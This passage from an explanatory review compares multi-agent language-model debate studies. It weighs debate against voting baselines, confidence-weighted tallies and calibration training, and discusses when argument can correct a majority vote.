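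Wu and colleagues found that the share of puzzles the group got right rose during deliberation from 17% to 69% with four characters, from 6% to 47% with six, and from 3% to 36% with eight. Some of this gain probably comes from working more slowly, because agents first assigned all the roles at once and then considered the characters one by one. A single agent might also improve by reviewing each character in turn, but the main results include no such control. Strong initial performance was the best predictor of final accuracy. Showing agents each other's confidence, changing the order of discussion or adding a second pass had no clear effect.

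Yao and colleagues' three-agent groups also outscored their best member's model in most cases on MMLU-Pro. Two Qwen agents and one Llama agent scored 73.0% without a judge, compared with 66.5% for Qwen alone. However, the study doesn't report the score from a vote on the agents' initial answers, and voting alone might have produced much of the gain.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, changed how agents debate and found an advantage over that vote. They start from Choi and colleagues' model but drop the assumption that every answer counts equally. Each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10, and more confident answers add more to the tally. If confident answers are right more often, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round.

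Suppose 60% of the answers an agent hears are right. If right answers have an average weight of 8 and wrong ones 5, right answers make up 4.8 / (4.8 + 2.0), or 71%, of the total weight. If the average weights are equal, the share stays at 60%. If they are reversed, it falls to 48%.

Language models are often overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained their agents with two rewards, one for giving the right answer and one for stating confidence that matched their accuracy. To vary the initial answers, they also sampled ten and kept five that included as many different answers as possible. This selection raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

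With both changes, debate beat the initial vote for both models on all eight sets of questions, including two not used in training, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. This comparison somewhat favours debate, because the vote used five samples from an untrained model while the debate used ten from a trained one. A closer comparison is with agents that had the same varied start and the same training to choose the best answer, but no reward for accurate confidence. The agents with that reward did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, although often by only a point or two. This is reasonable evidence that well-calibrated confidence helps debate, at least among small models trained to use it.

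### When argument can improve on a vote

These studies disagree partly because they compare debate with different baselines. Wu and colleagues report gains over the group's own first answers, and Yao and colleagues report gains over a single agent. The Choi, Wynn and Zhu studies all compare debate with a vote, which is harder to beat. None of these comparisons shows how much the agents would have improved by reconsidering alone.

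The rest depends largely on what kind of mistakes the agents make. In Choi and colleagues' arithmetic test, agents mostly made different mistakes, so a vote removed almost all of them. Discussion could then correct few answers but could change many right ones to wrong. In Wu and colleagues' four-character puzzles, by contrast, the initial vote solved 17% of cases while the average agent solved 35%. This suggests that weaker agents often outvoted a stronger one that had the answer, a problem that argument can correct but a vote can't.

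A good argument also works only if the other agents can recognise it as good. They can check a contradiction in a logic puzzle. But one of the CommonsenseQA questions in Wynn and colleagues' study asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". An agent with the right answer has little evidence to show its peers, which may be why discussion never helped on that benchmark. Even a checkable answer can lose if agents don't check it, as the arithmetic results show. When agents can't check an answer, they need another sign of quality, such as accurate confidence or reliable information about who the expert is, and they have to give it enough weight. In the survival tasks, teams that knew who their expert was still lost much of the expert's advantage by averaging its views with everyone else's.
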